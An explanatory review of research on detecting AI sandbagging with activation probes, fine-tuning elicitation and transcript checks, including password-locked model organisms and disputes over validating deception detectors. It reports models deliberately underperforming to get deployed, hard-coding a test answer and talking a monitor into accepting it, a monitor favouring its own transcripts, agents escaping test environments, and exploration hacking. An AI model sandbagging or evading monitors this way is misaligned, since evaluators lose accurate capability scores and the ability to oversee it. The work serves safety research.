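# Activation probes for sandbagging and the risk of obfuscated internal representations

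## Sandbagging, behavioural checks and activation probes

An AI model sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it could on an evaluation, such as a test of its ability to solve problems, write programs or find security flaws. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) traces the word to competitive sport, where a player holds back now to gain an advantage later.

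Sandbagging matters because developers use test scores to decide how tightly to guard a model. Before a release they measure dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and many have safety plans under which a high score triggers extra safeguards. If the score is too low, those safeguards may not be applied. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a dangerous model released with less protection than it needs, while neither its users nor outside parties understand the risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must test with methods that minimise both accidental underestimates and deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

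A model can also hold back on real work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats this as a separate threat, in which a model puts less than full effort into security review, monitoring or alignment research. Such work usually has no known correct answers to check against, and its overseer may be less capable than the model.

Evaluators have three broad ways to look for sandbagging: behavioural checks, probes, and elicitation by fine-tuning.

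A behavioural check uses only what the model outputs. A reviewer might read transcripts for mistakes that look staged, compare the results with those of a weaker model, reword the prompt to see whether the score jumps, or ask the model whether it held back. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought may contain an open decision to fail. In *White Box Control at UK AISI Update on Sandbagging*, Bloom and Cooney report that their colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Claude Sonnet 4 read 2,700 records of tests run in early 2025. It flagged 12 as possible sandbagging, and manual review cleared all 12. The team thought it unlikely that the check had missed any sandbagging but could not rule it out. Transcripts are also harder to check on the tests evaluators care about most, which are the ones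 earlier models could not pass. An older, trusted model reading them will often not know the right answer, so it has little chance of telling a faked mistake from an honest one.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes at each layer and token (a word or piece of a word) while it processes text. Researchers hope that when a model can give the right answer but gives a wrong one, its activations carry some trace of this, even if the transcript looks like an ordinary failure. Running a probe adds almost no computation because the model computes its activations anyway, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) point out in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. However, training a probe may take a lot of labelled data, and probing requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers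 often lack.

In elicitation by fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model on a few correct solutions and repeats the test. A large jump in the score suggests that the model already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a single demonstration often recovered most of a hidden ability on tasks with long written answers, while a multiple-choice knowledge test took a few hundred. Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging even if nobody learns whether the model was doing it. It works less well for detecting sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improve too. Taylor and colleagues saw this when one team at the institute hid sandbagging models among harmless ones and another team tried to find them.

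### How a linear probe works

The simplest and most studied kind of probe is linear. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a logistic regression on the residual stream at a single layer and token. The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In a large model, it has thousands of entries per token.

Training starts with labelled text. In the method Bloom and Cooney describe, a user asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. The researchers run these short chats through the model and record the activations at one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, they record them after the 14th layer. Each recorded vector *h* has a label *y*, which is 1 for dishonest text and 0 for honest text.

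Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* that turn each activation into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product *w*·*h* multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise the total of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the training examples, usually with a penalty on large weights so that the probe does not just memorise its data. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

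Consider a toy case with four entries instead of thousands, where w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3), h = (1.0, 0.2, −0.4, 0.5) and b = −0.3. The four products are 0.80, −0.10, −0.04 and 0.15, which add up to 0.81. Adding b gives 0.51, and σ(0.51) is about 0.62, so this token looks somewhat more like the dishonest training text than the honest text. The score depends on the examples the researcher picked, and is not a 62% chance that the model is sandbagging.

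A probe scores each token of an answer, so researchers must choose how to combine the scores. Suppose five tokens score 0.62, 0.10, 0.08, 0.95 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.37 and their maximum is 0.95. The mean can hide one informative token in a long stretch of harmless text, while the maximum can flag a whole answer because of one stray token. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) rescales the activations from layer 20 to a common mean and variance, then averages over every token of the response except the last five. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also test a probe that doesn't require combining scores. They ask the model whether it lied and read the activations only at its yes or no.

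The last step is to set the threshold above which the evaluator treats an answer as suspicious. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary chat, often a public dataset of instructions and answers called Alpaca, and choose the threshold that flags about 1% of the answers. If 10 out of 1,000 ordinary answers had a mean score above 0.35, the threshold would be 0.35, and the earlier five-token answer, which scored 0.37, would just exceed it.

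Researchers train a deception probe to separate honest from dishonest responses. Using it to detect sandbagging assumes that failing on purpose produces activations somewhat like those produced by lying. A sandbagging probe doesn't need that assumption because researchers train it directly on examples of deliberate underperformance, which they usually get by telling a model to do badly.

### Measuring a detector

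Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts, 50 sandbagged and 950 honest, and a detector flags 40 of the sandbagged ones and 19 of the honest ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of sandbagged transcripts flagged, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of honest transcripts flagged, is 2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of honest transcripts passed (98%), which is 89%. This is a fairer measure than plain accuracy when sandbagging is rare. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 95% of these transcripts correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

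All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Papers on probes often report it first, but a detector can rank cases very well and still be hard to use.

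Part of the trouble is that a few harmless transcripts get very high scores. These hardly affect the AUROC, but an evaluator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to set the threshold above nearly all of them, and many bad cases then fall below it. For example, in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

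The other problem is choosing a threshold. Researchers compute AUROC from labelled transcripts of honest and sandbagged answers. An evaluator facing a new model has no such transcripts, and has to set the threshold using other data, such as ordinary chat. Suppose honest exam answers score between 0.10 and 0.20 and sandbagged ones between 0.30 and 0.40. The AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but a chat-based threshold of 0.45 would miss every sandbagged answer, and one of 0.05 would flag every answer, including the honest ones. Bloom and Cooney make this point about their own probes, and call their use of the chat threshold "relatively unprincipled".

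A probe's scores can also shift from one question to the next. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which tests probes on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, warns that a probe can rank both requests in each pair correctly even when the scores overlap too much across pairs for a single threshold to work. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 0.2 and 0.1 in one pair and 0.9 and 0.8 in another, the probe ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates harmful from harmless requests because the second harmless request scores higher than the first harmful one.

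Mistakes in evaluation code can also distort a probe's reported performance. An influential paper from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that its deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

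### Models built to sandbag

Computing any of these figures requires transcripts with known labels. These are hard to get for sandbagging, because a model that can't do a task may give the same wrong answer as one that is deliberately failing it. Researchers therefore build "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology for models that are intentionally given a known bad behaviour so that detectors can be tested on them.

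The usual model organism of sandbagging is a password-locked model. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the design, starting from a distinction between possessing a capability and exhibiting it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but could not include a French dictionary. A capability the model possesses is hidden if the evaluator does not know such a prompt.

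Password-locking deliberately creates that situation. The researchers fine-tune a model on prompts for a task, pairing those that contain a password with a strong model's answers and the rest with a weak model's. The resulting model performs well when the prompt contains the password and imitates the weak model otherwise. In one experiment, a seven-billion-parameter coding model learned to write programs as poor as those of a one-billion-parameter model.

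If a model's score rises when the researcher supplies the password, the model already had the skill, provided that the password carries no hint about how to do the task. Taylor and colleagues required their sandbagging models to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, by a statistically significant margin. The password also helps researchers test probes, because they can run the same model on the same question with the underperformance switched on or off. They can then see whether the probe's score changes with the underperformance or stays high whatever the fine-tuned model is doing.

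### Instructions, training and a model's own reasons

In prompted sandbagging, a model underperforms because of an instruction in its prompt. Much of the early evidence on probes comes from this kind of sandbagging, which is easy to produce. The instruction leaves traces in the activations, so a probe that seems to detect deliberate failure may instead be detecting the instruction.

Trained sandbagging involves no such instruction. Researchers instil it by fine-tuning, as with password-locked models, so the prompt at test time can look normal. It is uncertain whether these models underperform deliberately. A model trained to copy a weaker one may have learned a reflex, without representing itself as holding back, in which case a deception probe would have nothing to detect. Cooney and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green, which is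 lying only if it still believes otherwise. They tried to build model organisms that do hold the hidden belief. One of them underperforms on maths questions in English and answers normally in any other language. On maths questions unlike those in its training, its chain of thought discussed sandbagging 94% of the time on average. This is decent evidence of more than a reflex, although the training data had included reasoning of that kind.

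Evaluators worry most about sandbagging that a model adopts for its own reasons. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says in a 2026 risk report that a model might lower its score to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

Some experiments don't instruct the model to fail but still supply a motive for it to do so. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one where researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) quotes the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model on a similar test: "Should we purposely sabotage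 ourselves to get deployed?"

Evidence from less contrived settings is harder to interpret. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the finding stated in its title, about one of OpenAI's models. But weak results on a particular kind of task do not reveal a motive, and they can have more ordinary causes. For example, Taylor and colleagues mention that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it, which leaves an ability that neither the developer nor the model deliberately hid.

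A model that sandbags for its own reasons could be easier or harder to catch than the laboratory versions. It would have to work out when to fail, on which tasks and by how much, and today's models might need to do some of that in writing, where a reviewer could see it. But it might also adapt to attempts to elicit its full abilities, which a password-locked model does not do. Bloom and Cooney suspect that model organisms made by fine-tuning are the most realistic, followed by models responding to an incentive and then models following an instruction. They say they have no theory to support this ranking, or to explain why catching prompted sandbagging is evidence that a probe could catch any other kind.

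## Four views on how far probes can be trusted

Most of the disagreement about probes is over what a good test result would prove. Four positions recur, and their supporters overlap. Chris Cundy of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, co-wrote the most ambitious recent study of probes and the auditing-game study, which recommends that developers rely on fine-tuning for now. Bilal Chughtai helped write Apollo Research's deception-probe paper and later a critique questioning how anyone could test such a probe.

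### Probes will scale

FAR.AI's researchers are the most optimistic about probes. They start from a weakness in behavioural checks, which often rely on a second AI model to read the transcripts and so need that monitor to be both capable and trustworthy. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) describes two models that FAR.AI's deception team built to show how this can go wrong. One judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it always passed its own when they contained help with bioweapons. It recognised its own transcripts without any label. The other hard-coded the answer to the only test case it had for a programming problem, then argued that this was acceptable. A small monitor model accepted the argument, even though the researchers had warned it to look out for hard-coding.

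A probe avoids both problems. It can't be persuaded, because it is only a weighted sum, and it doesn't need to be more capable than the model, because it reads what the model has already computed. It also costs far less to run than a strong monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that cost is one reason developers had not put strong monitors on AI agents that later misbehaved.

A probe also doesn't need a readable chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that developers have accidentally put training pressure on the chain of thought several times, and that models can do more and more without one. The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* gives similar reasons for studying activations, and adds that future models may stop reasoning in natural language altogether.

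The FAR.AI team expects strategic lying to leave a trace in a model's activations. A model that lies only when it expects to get away with it, or that invents a plausible excuse, has to keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is hiding it. That information should then be in its activations, where a good enough probe could find it. The team distinguishes this from reflexive lying, and accepts that a model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when someone asks whether it is misaligned.

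This would let a probe settle cases that no reader of transcripts could. Suppose two models deny, in the same words, that they secretly promote a certain company, and only one of them is lying. A monitor that sees only the text cannot tell which. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that one of their probes separated such a pair almost perfectly.

Their definition of a lie leaves out intent, which is hard to establish. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that the model believes to be false. Let C be the context, meaning everything before the model's final response, including its reasoning. Let S be the set of statements that the response asserts. The response contains a knowing falsehood for model M if, for at least one statement s in S,

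Bel_M(¬s | C)

In words, M believes in context C that s is false. The definition depends on belief, not accuracy. If a model mistakenly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia and answered "Canberra", it would be stating a knowing falsehood, even though the answer is right. True statements chosen to mislead would not count.

The difficult part is showing what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any one of three kinds of evidence that it believes a statement:

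- The context clearly supports the statement. For example, a tool has just reported that a program failed its tests, and the model says that it passed.
- The model makes the statement once nothing is pushing it to say the opposite. The researchers remove the pressure with the smallest possible change to the prompt, and check that the model now makes the statement with high probability.
- The model did well in training on text that it could not have predicted well without taking the statement as true. This covers well-known facts, as well as beliefs that researchers instil by fine-tuning.

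Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood *contextual* if the evidence against it is in the context, and *introspective* if identifying it requires knowledge of the particular model. Anyone can label a transcript with a contextual falsehood without knowing anything about the model, and can reuse it to train probes for other models. The researchers train on contextual falsehoods because these are much easier to collect, and they hope the resulting probes will catch introspective ones too.

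Sandbagging is mostly introspective. A natural way to show it is to remove the pressure to underperform, for example by repeating an exam question without the warning that a high score will block deployment. Poor work doesn't always make a claim, though, as a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question does. A model that writes a mediocre program on purpose has not lied until it is asked whether it did its best and says yes. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore add a follow-up question and a prewritten reply to the transcript and run the probe on those.

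They also admit that their probes can be no more accurate than the model's own beliefs, and that if a model does harm only while acting out a particular persona, an auditor who probes it at other times may find nothing.

### Probes as one tool among several

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute distinguish two things people might want from a lie detector, which they call the weak hope and the strong hope.

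Under the weak hope, a detector is one of many tools in an audit. It can be useful even if it responds to something that merely correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour, and moderate accuracy is enough because auditors will combine it with other evidence. In a sandbagging audit, a raised probe score on one test could justify spending more time fine-tuning on that test. This standard is fairly simple to check. An auditing game like the one Taylor and colleagues ran may be enough, and nobody has to settle what the models believe.

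The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, whether or not the model is honest. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming, with at least 95% probability, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. An auditor making this claim has to rely on the detector not flagging a lie, and so needs to know how often it misses lies, including lies unlike any in its tests.

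Cooney and colleagues sketch the full argument needed to support such a claim and find several gaps in it. Whoever builds the test models must prove that those models believe the opposite of what they say. A model might also recognise that researchers are evaluating a lie detector, tell lies that are easy to catch, and save subtler ones for later. Finally, training at a leading AI company may push a model towards undetectable lies harder than any test team can, because the company has far more computing power and data.

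The weak hope matters because the aim is to prevent harm whatever a model believes, and because it is probably possible to train a model that has bad goals but is not aware enough of them to report them honestly. The strong hope matters because the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its goal across many separate conversations. Evidence of that knowledge would also be more informative than a single bad action or a suspiciously low test score, either of which could be a one-off mistake.

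Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible. Their main reason is that probes that did well on prompted lies did much worse on models trained to lie.

### Nobody can yet validate a deception probe

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field has a more basic problem. To measure a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they lack such examples for strategic deception, the kind that matters most. In strategic deception, an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. The paper sets aside problems such as flattery because developers can measure and correct those by ordinary means, whereas a strategic deceiver might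 work against the measurement.

They adapt a scale that biologists use for animals:

- *Passive deception* involves no decision at all. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop doing so.
- *Conditioned deception* responds to circumstances, but only as an instinct or a learned habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and its owner wrongly concludes that it needs the toilet. The AI example is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.
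- *Tactical deception* is an action taken because of its effect on someone else's mind. A poker player who bluffs has a view of what the opponent will think, and would play differently if that view changed. A model that fails a test because it reasons that a low score will get it deployed belongs here.

Conditioned and tactical deception can look the same from outside, so a researcher has to change the situation to tell them apart. The dog is probably acting from habit if it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it. With a sandbagging model, the researcher could change the consequences of a low score and see whether the model's performance changes.

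Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of being harsh about certain people. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit because the training was so narrow, but the summaries alone cannot show which explanation is right.

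The difference matters for probes because the two kinds of deception may have little in common inside the model. A perfect detector of tactical deception might miss every case of reflexive deception. If a test set mixes the two, a probe's overall score is hard to interpret.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Role-play makes labelling harder still. Chat models are usually reluctant to deceive, so researchers often write a story that calls for it. One item in MASK, a benchmark of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards classified documents under the White House and is asked by the president about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a passage of fiction that described its own rigid posture and steady voice as it assured the president that everything was secure. Under MASK's rules, this would count as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model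 was trying to fool anyone, any more than a novelist is trying to fool readers. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it very often guessed an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They note that asking the question may itself have made the model more suspicious.

Another of their examples is closer to sandbagging. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit it. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was probably looking for a compromise between refusing and following the one-letter instruction, although it may have intended to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

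A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often use one conversation to establish what a model believes, then count it as a lie when the model contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When Gemini was playing the MASK characters, telling it "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made it use its own name again. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed its belief about what it was, in which case calling itself Qwen was honest.

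Biologists can more easily infer what an animal believes because they know roughly what it wants. A hungry animal that walks past a closed box of food probably doesn't know the food is there. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In ordinary chat, the model also takes no separate actions to compare with its words.

### Five ways around the labelling problem

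Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find all of them useful but none sufficient.

Researchers could look for statements the model knows are false and ignore its intent, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a model that cannot knowingly say something false will struggle to deceive. But this approach has the same difficulties. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answer is wrong, or it may believe that the trigger changes which answer is right. It is also unclear whether a line spoken in a role-play is a falsehood.

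The chain of thought can also supply labels. If a model writes that it is going to fail on purpose, there is little doubt that it is sandbagging. But every positive example then contains a written plan, so a probe may learn to recognise such writing and miss deception that the model doesn't write down. Future models may leave more of their reasoning unwritten, or write it in an encoded form.

Fine-tuning a model organism seems more promising because researchers know what they trained the model to do, but they still don't know what it came to believe. Some train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, but this doesn't always instil the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. If they also train the model to hide the belief well, they lose their best evidence that the model holds it.

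Deception that arises on its own in realistic tasks avoids some of this artificiality. When an agent edits files and runs programs, observers can check whether its actions contradict what it says. But such cases have many possible explanations, and in November 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. More cases have since appeared, though researchers still have to work out what the agents believed. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues cited agents that had escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people, seemingly aware that their overseers would object.

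The last workaround is to train a probe on simple lies and hope that it also catches strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, noting that machine learning has often generalised in this way. They object that nobody can check, because there are no agreed examples of strategic deception to test the probe on. A developer deciding whether to pause a deployment because a probe fired would need evidence that it works on strategic deception.

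Even with good labels, a good probe requires different lies to have something in common inside the model. FAR.AI assumes that they do, at least when the lying is strategic, while Smith and colleagues treat this as an open question. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. The program may have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves. They don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a clear pattern in behaviour need not have a common internal cause that a probe could detect.

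### Is a password-locked model deceiving anyone?

Much of the evidence on trained sandbagging comes from password-locked models, which Smith and colleagues think are probably deceptive only in the conditioned sense. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, an informal commentary on their auditing game, similarly say that the password-locked models they built probably did not think of themselves as sandbagging.

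Taylor and Bloom also say that password-locking has the same structure as harmless under-elicitation, where an evaluator has failed to find the prompt that brings out a model's best work. An honest model that does better when asked to work step by step resembles a locked model that does better with its password, because in both cases the evaluator hasn't tried something that would raise the score.

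Some evidence points the other way. Cedar, one of the locked models, set off deception probes on several tests, which Taylor and Bloom take as a weak sign that it was "dimly aware" of what it was doing. An earlier model, Tarun, learned from examples produced under instructions to underperform rather than from a weaker model's answers. It made obviously intentional mistakes and was probably more aware that it was sandbagging. Probes and direct questioning worked better on it.

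Taylor and colleagues also mention that a dangerous model might sandbag without representing itself as doing so. Its evaluation score would still be too low, but a deception probe would give no warning.

### Verifying beliefs, and the circularity that remains

One reply to the role-play problem is to decide in advance whose beliefs count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the beliefs of the model's default assistant persona. They ask the model the same question five times while it acts as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and take a consistent answer as its default belief. Anything that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the model is playing a flat-earther who would sincerely say it. They use this standard because the user receives the same false information whatever happened inside the model. Many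 existing probes failed by this standard.

The definition suits capability tests, where an evaluator wants to know whether the model could have given the right answer under normal conditions. But it can class an answer as a lie even when the model believes it. If the system prompt really convinced Gemini that it was Qwen, for example, its answer would still count as a lie, and a probe that correctly found no deception would be marked wrong.

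Cooney and colleagues try instead to verify that their model organisms hold the beliefs they deny. They look for the belief in the chain of thought, then set tasks where the belief is relevant but not asked about. Some of their models believe that the user is a woman and deny knowing the user's gender. Such a model should use the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. On tasks like this, the gender models built on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the intended belief 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so 78% of the time. Even a fully consistent model would score below 100%, because some tasks allow a good answer that doesn't use the belief. By comparison, an earlier group's model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time.

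This is much better evidence than a change in behaviour after a trigger, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in it. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test sets only from lies that some method can detect in some setting. On their own models, a judge that read the chain of thought was the best detector, partly because they had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief. Nobody knows whether lies that one method can verify are also easier for other methods to catch. If they are, these test sets make every detector look better than it is.

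The circularity can also make it hard to count bad results against a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on Cooney and colleagues' maths sandbagger, which denies holding back. The probe detected the false denials poorly. After investigating further, they concluded that the probe was probably working and that the model did not necessarily believe it was sandbagging when asked. The probe did well once the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports their conclusion. Yet this was one of the models whose beliefs Cooney and colleagues had verified most successfully, since it reasoned about sandbagging on nearly all new maths problems. Both groups may be right, because a model can follow a policy while solving problems but fail to recall it when asked. But if researchers explained every miss by saying the model lacked the belief, no result could count against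 a probe.

Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of model organisms that anyone can download. They think none has enough evidence of belief to test a detector for the strong hope.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence that they hold the hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked models | Imitate a weaker model unless the prompt has a password | None sought; the builders checked behaviour only |
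| Sandbagging auditing game | The same, with distracting habits added | None sought |
| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and resist confessing | None sought |
| Taboo | Give hints about a secret word but never say it | The word never appears in training, but the models may have learned only a pattern of hints |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow a coded instruction while denying that they can read it | The decoded text never appears in training, but the models may have learned a pattern |
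| Soft-Trigger | Underperform on yes-or-no questions after certain kinds of phrase | The test phrases are new, but the models may react to the general type |
| Gender Secret | Assume the user's gender and deny knowing it | The belief shows up in new tasks, though less reliably than the original tests suggested |

Three of the seven families underperform on tests, and the evidence of belief is weak in all three. These are the public models most like a sandbagging AI, so earlier results on them, good or bad, provide little evidence about whether a probe can detect a model that knows it is holding back.

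### Recovering the ability matters more than catching the lie

An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do may be able to avoid these questions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a capability evaluation as a way to set an upper limit on the score that particular models will achieve. If that limit is sound, it doesn't matter whether the model was lying, acting on reflex or responding to a bad prompt.

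Taylor and colleagues give this as a reason to put elicitation before detection. A detector can fail by missing a sandbagger or by flagging an honest model, whereas elicitation only has to ensure that no model underperforms. If fine-tuning also improves an honest model, the evaluator gets a more accurate score.

Roger (2025), one of the inventors of password-locking, argues in the talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* that training can succeed where asking fails because a model has a good deal of control over its outputs but little over its own training. If someone asks it to lie, it can give a different answer. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, makes the correct answer more likely without going through the model's reasoning. Roger draws a comparison with models that refuse harmful requests, which can resist many clever prompts but comply after fine-tuning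 on just ten harmful examples.

*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* is an early statement of the idea. It says that if a model is not wildly superhuman and can do a task, and you can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can almost always get the model to do it. In the paper's example, the evaluator has no idea how to hack a certain computer, but a blue banana can appear on it only if someone has hacked it. The evaluator can reward the model whenever the banana appears, without understanding the attack or the model's motives.

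There is also a case for behavioural checks, as long as models still need to plan their sandbagging in writing. Taylor and colleagues think catching this reasoning in the chain of thought may be the best hope of detecting sandbagging. Smith and colleagues observe that the most sophisticated deception they know of in current models relies on written reasoning.

Elicitation by training works only if the training tasks resemble the test closely enough that a model can't do well on one and badly on the other. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that even AI supervisors weaker than the model could recover most of a hidden ability, but only when the model could not tell training from deployment. Training by reward can also strengthen only what the model tries, so a model can resist it by never making a good attempt, a tactic known as exploration hacking. For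 open-ended work such as research, there may be no good example answers to train on and no reliable way to judge the results.

Roger also questions the evidence from password-locked models, because their training included correct solutions, whereas a scheming model might work out a hacking technique it had never seen anyone use. He expects elicitation to be easy for models below human level, uncertain around human level, and too unreliable to depend on for superintelligent ones.

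FAR.AI's team accepts that fine-tuning on correct answers can reduce sandbagging on capability tests, but doubts that alignment tests have an equivalent. Those tests measure what a model would choose to do, for example when it thinks nobody is watching, so training it on the right answers might only teach it to pass them. Taylor and colleagues also want better detectors alongside elicitation, so developers can find out whether a model is scheming, coordinate a response and check that the elicitation worked.

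### Where the views part

The case for scaling depends on whether different kinds of deception share a mechanism inside the model. If they do, training a probe on more lies that are easy to produce and label should help it catch strategic sandbagging. If each kind has its own mechanism, the probe could get better at detecting those lies without getting better at detecting other kinds. FAR.AI's position would be stronger if probes detected many kinds of lie that were absent from their training data, although Smith and colleagues would still ask whether any of those lies was strategic.

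Researchers also disagree about what a probe's failure means. Missing a password-locked model is a serious problem for someone who wants to catch all hidden underperformance, but it matters much less to someone who thinks the model wasn't concealing anything. Better model organisms could narrow this disagreement, but their builders would still have to show what the models believe.

Researchers also disagree about which method will weaken first as models improve. Chains of thought may become less readable, and fine-tuning may stop working on models that can recognise training. FAR.AI expects probes to last longer because a model needs its internal representations to function, so it can't easily change them to escape detection. Cooney and colleagues note that they did not test models trained to evade the detectors.

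Finally, the views differ on whether it is enough to remove sandbagging without finding out whether the model was sandbagging. It may be enough for a biology test with an answer key, because the developer can fine-tune the model, record the higher score and strengthen the safeguards. A developer who suspects that a model is holding back on safety research has no answer key, and also needs to know whether to trust the model with the next project.

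## What a sandbagging probe responds to

A probe that scores sandbagged answers above honest ones may be detecting the model's intention to fail. It may instead be detecting something that accompanied the failure in the experiment, such as the instruction to fail, traces of the fine-tuning that instilled the behaviour, or features typical of exam questions. Any of these signals can produce an excellent AUROC in the laboratory, but only a probe that detects the intention would help much against a model that sandbags without having been instructed or deliberately trained to do so.

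### Apollo Research's probes

Most later work builds on or disputes one result from Apollo Research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They tried two training sets, one using contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other using responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

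Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic deception by the same model. In one test, the model plays a trading assistant that makes an insider trade under pressure, then lies about it or confesses. In another, it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. Across the test sets, AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Even so, the researchers judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence against deception.

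The catch rate depended on the threshold error that Cooney and colleagues found. The paper's method averages the token scores within each ordinary answer before setting the threshold, but the released code pooled the token scores from all the answers and took the 99th percentile, which gives long answers more weight than short ones.

Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores pooled across answers can make it too low. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, all scoring about 0.1, and the other three have five tokens each, all scoring about 0.6. The three short answers supply 15 of the 19,415 tokens, or less than 0.1%, so the 99th percentile is about 0.1. A threshold just above that would flag three answers in 100 instead of the intended one.

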